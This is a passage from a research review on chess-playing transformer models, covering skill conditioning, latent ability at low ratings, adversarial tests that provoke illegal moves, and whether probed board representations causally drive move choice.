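Other chess models make part of this question easier to study because they do not have to guess how strong the players are. Allie, which Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, introduced, reads a game as a sequence of moves, as Chess-GPT does, but both players' ratings come first. Its designers represent a rating k as a point on a straight line between two learned vectors:

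e_k = γ · e_weak + (1 − γ) · e_strong, with γ = (3000 − k)/2500

Allie was therefore designed with a skill direction, while Chess-GPT learned one from the moves. When Allie played without search and its rating input matched its human opponents' ratings, it performed at about 1134 against players rated 1100 but only about 2136 against players rated 2500. A high rating in the input cannot give a model ability that it lacks, which is consistent with the small gain Chess-GPT made from the normal starting position.

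*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examines the opposite case, in which a model plays worse than it could. The model is Maia-2, which predicts the move a person would make, given a position and the players' ratings. The researchers collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when given a low rating and finds the best move when given a high one. Probes for 172 chess concepts were about 96% accurate at every rating, which suggests that a low rating does not make the model represent threats less accurately.

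Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the network's last layer to choose the best move. On new positions with ratings below 1200, accuracy rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when the new layer had learned only from activations at the highest rating. Retraining on correct answers is a strong intervention, so they also tried amplifying features related to the relevant concept, which raised accuracy to 42.7%. Amplifying randomly chosen features raised it to only 16.3%. Karvonen's skill vector experiment lacks this kind of control.

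The result makes his explanation more plausible, because it shows that a chess model can play like a beginner while its activations still contain the information needed to play better. But Maia-2 receives the board directly, and Jiao and colleagues took their positions from human games, so their experiment cannot show whether Chess-GPT still tracks the board well after 20 random moves.

Maia-3, a later model in the same series, represents ratings along a straight line, much as Allie does. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, removed each of its attention heads in turn and measured how much the model's score for a move changed. When he raised the rating from 700 to 2500, the heads that mattered most for forks were on average 0.5 to 0.9 layers deeper in the eight-layer network. The shift was smaller for quiet moves and blunders.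 The rating therefore changes which parts of the network the model relies on to evaluate moves, not just its final choice among them. Chess-GPT may be similar, since Karvonen got his best improvements by adding the skill vector across the last four or five layers.

One could test his explanation directly by giving a model like Allie a high rating and a random opening. If the model still played badly, imitation of weak players could not be the reason. Zhang and colleagues tested Allie on games of random moves, and its top choice was legal 99.9% of the time, or 96.6% when the king was in check. They did not measure how strong its chosen moves were.

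## Unfamiliar positions, adversarial games and the dispute over causation

Allie's 99.9% on random games is an average, as are the legal move rates reported for Chess-GPT. Soundness is a stricter standard. A model is sound if it never produces an illegal move after any legal sequence of moves. If W(s) is the set of legal moves after the sequence s, and m(s) is the move the model plays, soundness means

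m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal sequence s that leaves at least one legal move

A legal move rate above 99% cannot prove that a model is sound, because the rate covers only the positions in the test games, and a single counterexample in any other position would prove the model unsound. Suppose a model had never learned that a king cannot castle after it has moved, even if it returns to its starting square. Few games reach a position where the king has returned, so the model could still score well above 99%.

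### An opponent that provokes illegal moves

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched systematically for counterexamples. They trained 24 GPT models, one for each combination of four training methods and six sets of games. Each model had 12 layers and 86 million parameters. Two of the sets were Karvonen's 16 million Lichess games and an 8-million-game version of his Stockfish dataset. They did not test Chess-GPT itself, and their models read each move as a starting square and an ending square instead of as PGN characters.

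Balogh and Jelasity began each of 1,000 games per model with 10 moves from a training game, counting each side's moves separately. The model then played Black, always choosing its most likely move, against a program that could play only legal moves. The model failed if it replied with an illegal move or ended the game while legal moves remained.

The strongest opponent, the Illegal Move Oracle, looks one move ahead and plays the legal move after which the model would give the highest probability to any single illegal reply. The Board State Oracle instead plays the move after which a linear probe's reading of the board is most wrong. If the model chooses its moves using the board state that the probe decodes, this should also provoke many illegal replies.

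The table shows how often the model trained on the Lichess games to predict the next token failed against each opponent.

| Opponent's moves | Familiar opening | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal Move Oracle | about 38–39% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |
| Board State Oracle | about 6% | 8.0% | 14.8% | 24.5% |
| Least likely legal move | about 7% | 16.5% | 27.0% | 37.4% |
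| Random legal move | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| Model's own favourite move | 28.7% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 35.1% |

The approximate figures come from subtracting the increases that Balogh and Jelasity report from the rates after random openings.

On ordinary games, 99.85% of this model's moves were legal. If errors were independent, about 6% of games in which the model makes 40 moves would include an illegal one, far fewer than the share in which the Illegal Move Oracle induced one. A refined version of the attack, which adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies, succeeded in 48.1% of games from familiar openings. None of the 24 models was sound, and most failed in almost every game against at least one opponent.

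Some of these failures have little to do with the board. When the opponent played the moves the model ranked highest, the model wrongly ended the game about seven times as often as it made an illegal move. Around 70% of the Lichess games end before the rules require it, usually because a player resigns after a serious mistake, so the model has probably learned to end games where people do. Against the Illegal Move Oracle, however, most models failed mainly by making illegal moves.

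Balogh and Jelasity think that models trained on many human games look sound because they steer play back towards familiar positions. Such a model gives most of its probability to a few sensible moves, which are nearly always legal in positions that people reach. Random openings remove this protection, and failure rates rise with the length of the opening.

These results also help determine whether Chess-GPT still tracks the board after 20 random moves, a question its much lower win rate leaves open. Against a random mover, the Lichess model failed in 24.4% of games after such an opening. From familiar openings, it made about 25 replies per game against this opponent. At that length, a 24.4% failure rate means roughly one failure per 100 replies. This seems too small to explain the drop in playing strength, so Karvonen's explanation that the model imitates weak players remains plausible.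 But a model can also misplace a piece in its internal board and lose without breaking a rule.

The models also broke down in games longer than those they had trained on. Balogh and Jelasity removed all training games of more than 150 moves, or 75 by each side, and many models became extremely unreliable soon after that point. Models trained on large datasets to spread their probability evenly over all legal moves were the worst affected. The Lichess model trained this way had the highest legal move rate of all 24 models on ordinary games, at 99.98%, but failed in 91.4% of games against a random mover. Its games lasted about 142 moves on average, compared with about 60 for the next-token model, which probably played well enough to finish most games sooner.

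Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the models lack an abstract representation of the board that is independent of game length. The cause may be simpler, since a GPT-2 model learns a separate vector for each place in the sequence, and the vectors beyond the training length receive no training. However, the researchers also trained LLaMA-style models, which encode sequence position differently, and the corresponding model still failed in 88.8% of games against an opponent that moved at random.

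### More games or different games?

Balogh and Jelasity's six datasets let researchers examine Karvonen's data-size hypothesis within chess. The table covers their next-token models, and its last two columns show failures from familiar openings.

| Training games | Legal moves on new games | Squares the probe gets right | Failures, random mover | Failures, refined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34% | 84.2% | 95.4% | 100% |
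| 2 million random | 99.14% | 91.8% | 85.4% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 95.5% | 67.3% | 99.4% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 96.40% | 90.1% | 82.3% | 100% |
| 8 million Stockfish | 99.77% | 96.4% | 14.9% | 64.4% |
| 16 million Lichess | 99.85% | 97.0% | 10.7% | 48.1% |

Training on more games helped for every type of data. The three random datasets give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in size, and both the legal move rate and the probe's accuracy rise with size. But every model went through its data three times, so models with more games also trained for longer. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of more varied games from the effect of more training.

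The two sets of 500,000 games help test whether human play is the wrong kind of training data. The models trained on them made legal moves about equally often, but probes decoded the board more accurately from the model trained on high-quality games. Part of that advantage may come from the test, since each probe was tested on the kind of games its model had trained on, and positions from purposeful play are easier to guess. Still, there is no sign that training on such games prevents a model from representing the board.

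Random games do have one advantage as training data. A model trained only on sensible moves sees neither illegal moves nor terrible ones, so nothing in its training teaches it to tell them apart. Balogh and Jelasity compared the moves each model gave at least 1% probability with the full set of legal moves, and found a closer match for models trained on random games. This comparison measures how much of the legal range a model covers, not whether its most probable move is legal.

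The chess evidence therefore supports the data-size hypothesis, but it does not settle the Othello case. The direct test would be to train an Othello model on millions of human games, which neither Karvonen nor Balogh and Jelasity did. An easier test would be to train one on only 112,000 of the random Othello games. If that model represented the board as poorly as the championship model does, the number of games would be enough to explain the gap.

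### Networks trained to output the board

Another way to study unfamiliar positions is to train a network to report the board. *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) does this with 10 million Lichess games. After every move, its networks output 75 facts, which cover the 64 squares, the player to move, castling and en passant rights, and two move counters. An answer counts as correct only if all 75 are right. The paper compares a transformer with three recurrent designs, which carry a running summary of the game from one move to the next.

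The networks were tested on 10,000 new human games and on 10,000 games of random legal moves cut to the same lengths. At the largest size, 35 to 43 million parameters, the four designs were exactly right in 99.95–99.99% of positions from the human games and 96.60–99.03% of positions from the random ones. Random games left at their natural length were much harder. The best network scored around 80% on them, and one design that had scored 98.71% on the shortened games fell to 61.19%.

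This evidence bears only indirectly on models like Chess-GPT. Walker and Lyons gave their networks the correct position after every move in training, while a next-move model gets no such labels and may learn only as much of the board as helps it predict moves. Their networks also did not have to choose moves, so the benchmark cannot show whether a model would use the board it computes. It does show that a network of about Chess-GPT's size can track human games almost perfectly, and that gaps remain in unfamiliar positions even with perfect training labels. The weaknesses that Balogh and Jelasity found therefore need not come from next-move training alone.

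In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on GPT-4o, a general language model from 2024. They gave it the records of 10,000 Lichess games, cut to between 5 and 50 moves, and asked it to write out the resulting positions. They then played random four-move continuations from its answers and checked whether these were also legal from the real positions. The share that were legal fell from about 0.6 for the shortest records to 0.015 for the longest, although a single next move was still almost always legal. The result depends on the wording of the prompt, and a model may track a position that it cannot write out correctly. The result is also too old to show what current models can do.

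### Do the models use the board that probes find?

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that, in most of their models, the board found by a probe has no causal role in predicting the next move. Part of their evidence is that the Board State Oracle increased the probe's errors, but from familiar openings it provoked fewer failures than random moves did. When the Lichess model made an illegal move against the Oracle, that move was legal on the probe's board in only 19.3% of cases. The probe's board was usually accurate enough to rule out the move, but the model played it anyway.

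They also compared two gradients at the last layer. One, g_B, gives the direction in which a small change to the activations would most affect the probe's error about the board. The other, g_NT, does the same for the error in predicting the next token. Their measure of the angle between them is

cosine distance = 1 − (g_B · g_NT) / (|g_B| |g_NT|)

It is 0 for identical directions and 1 for perpendicular ones. The average for the Lichess model was 0.966, about what two random directions in a 768-dimensional space would typically give. So at this layer, changes that improve the board reading barely improve the choice of move.

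In another experiment, models learned to predict the board and the next token together. The last layer of the Lichess model trained this way represented the board almost perfectly in ordinary games. But from familiar openings, the model still failed about 35% of the time against the Illegal Move Oracle, only slightly less often than the model trained without board labels.

The successful board edits by Karvonen and in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* are evidence against the claim that probed boards play no causal part. They are more direct evidence of causation than a weak attack or a pair of perpendicular gradients, so the claim cannot hold for chess models in general.

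The two sets of results may be compatible, because they concern different layers. Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, whereas Karvonen's edits worked best in the middle layers and hardly at all in the last. A model could use its representation of the board in the middle layers to work out possible moves, and the board a probe finds in the last layer could be left over from that. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) found that the Othello model used the board causally only "in certain layers at certain game-length".

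This reconciliation is an inference, and the joint training result doesn't fully fit it. Training the last layer to show the board also changes earlier layers, so one might have expected the model to follow the rules better. The difference in positions may also matter, since the edits were made in the openings and middlegames of human games, while the attacks lead the model into strange positions, where it may rely more on unreliable shortcuts.

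Researchers could test both ideas in one experiment by training probes at every layer of Balogh and Jelasity's Lichess model and reading the board whenever an attack provokes an illegal move. If the middle-layer board is wrong, they could edit it to match the true position and see whether the model then plays a legal move. If it usually does, the model relies on that board and fails because the board is faulty. If the board was already right, or correcting it makes no difference, either later layers use it wrongly or the model chose its move by another route. Running the Board State Oracle with a middle-layer probe would be a simpler first step.

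### How a network computes the board

A transformer cannot replay a game one move at a time as a person would. While it processes a move, each layer can use only what lower layers computed for earlier moves. The network finishes computing the board after one move only in a late layer, so its early layers cannot use that board when they process the next move. An 8-layer network therefore has to combine information from dozens of moves in a few largely parallel steps.

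In 2024, researchers who examined Othello-GPT's individual components concluded that it probably tracks the board with a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules that each cover a small part of it. One rule applies when a player places a disc on A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and it shifts the model's estimate of B4, C4 and D4 towards "opponent's disc". The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the error. The researchers also found 610 neurons that are active almost exactly when certain patterns of discs make a particular move legal. They could not rule out that the model also uses a single compact algorithm. A large enough set of local rules could also, in principle, cover every case.

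Mei's *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* proposes an algorithm by which a GPT-2-style model trained on PGN strings computes the board. It is less clear whether chess models rely on local rules as heavily as Othello-GPT seems to. If they do, rules fitted to common positions should fail more often as positions become stranger, which is the pattern in Balogh and Jelasity's results. But a general algorithm that is only approximately right could produce the same pattern.

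The types of mistakes do not show which explanation is correct. One of the most common errors in Balogh and Jelasity's models was trying to move a piece that could not move, for example because another piece blocked it or because the player had to answer a check. A wrong internal board could cause this error, but so could a correct board with incomplete knowledge of the rules. Trying to move a piece from an empty square, or to move one of the opponent's pieces, would be stronger evidence of a wrong board.
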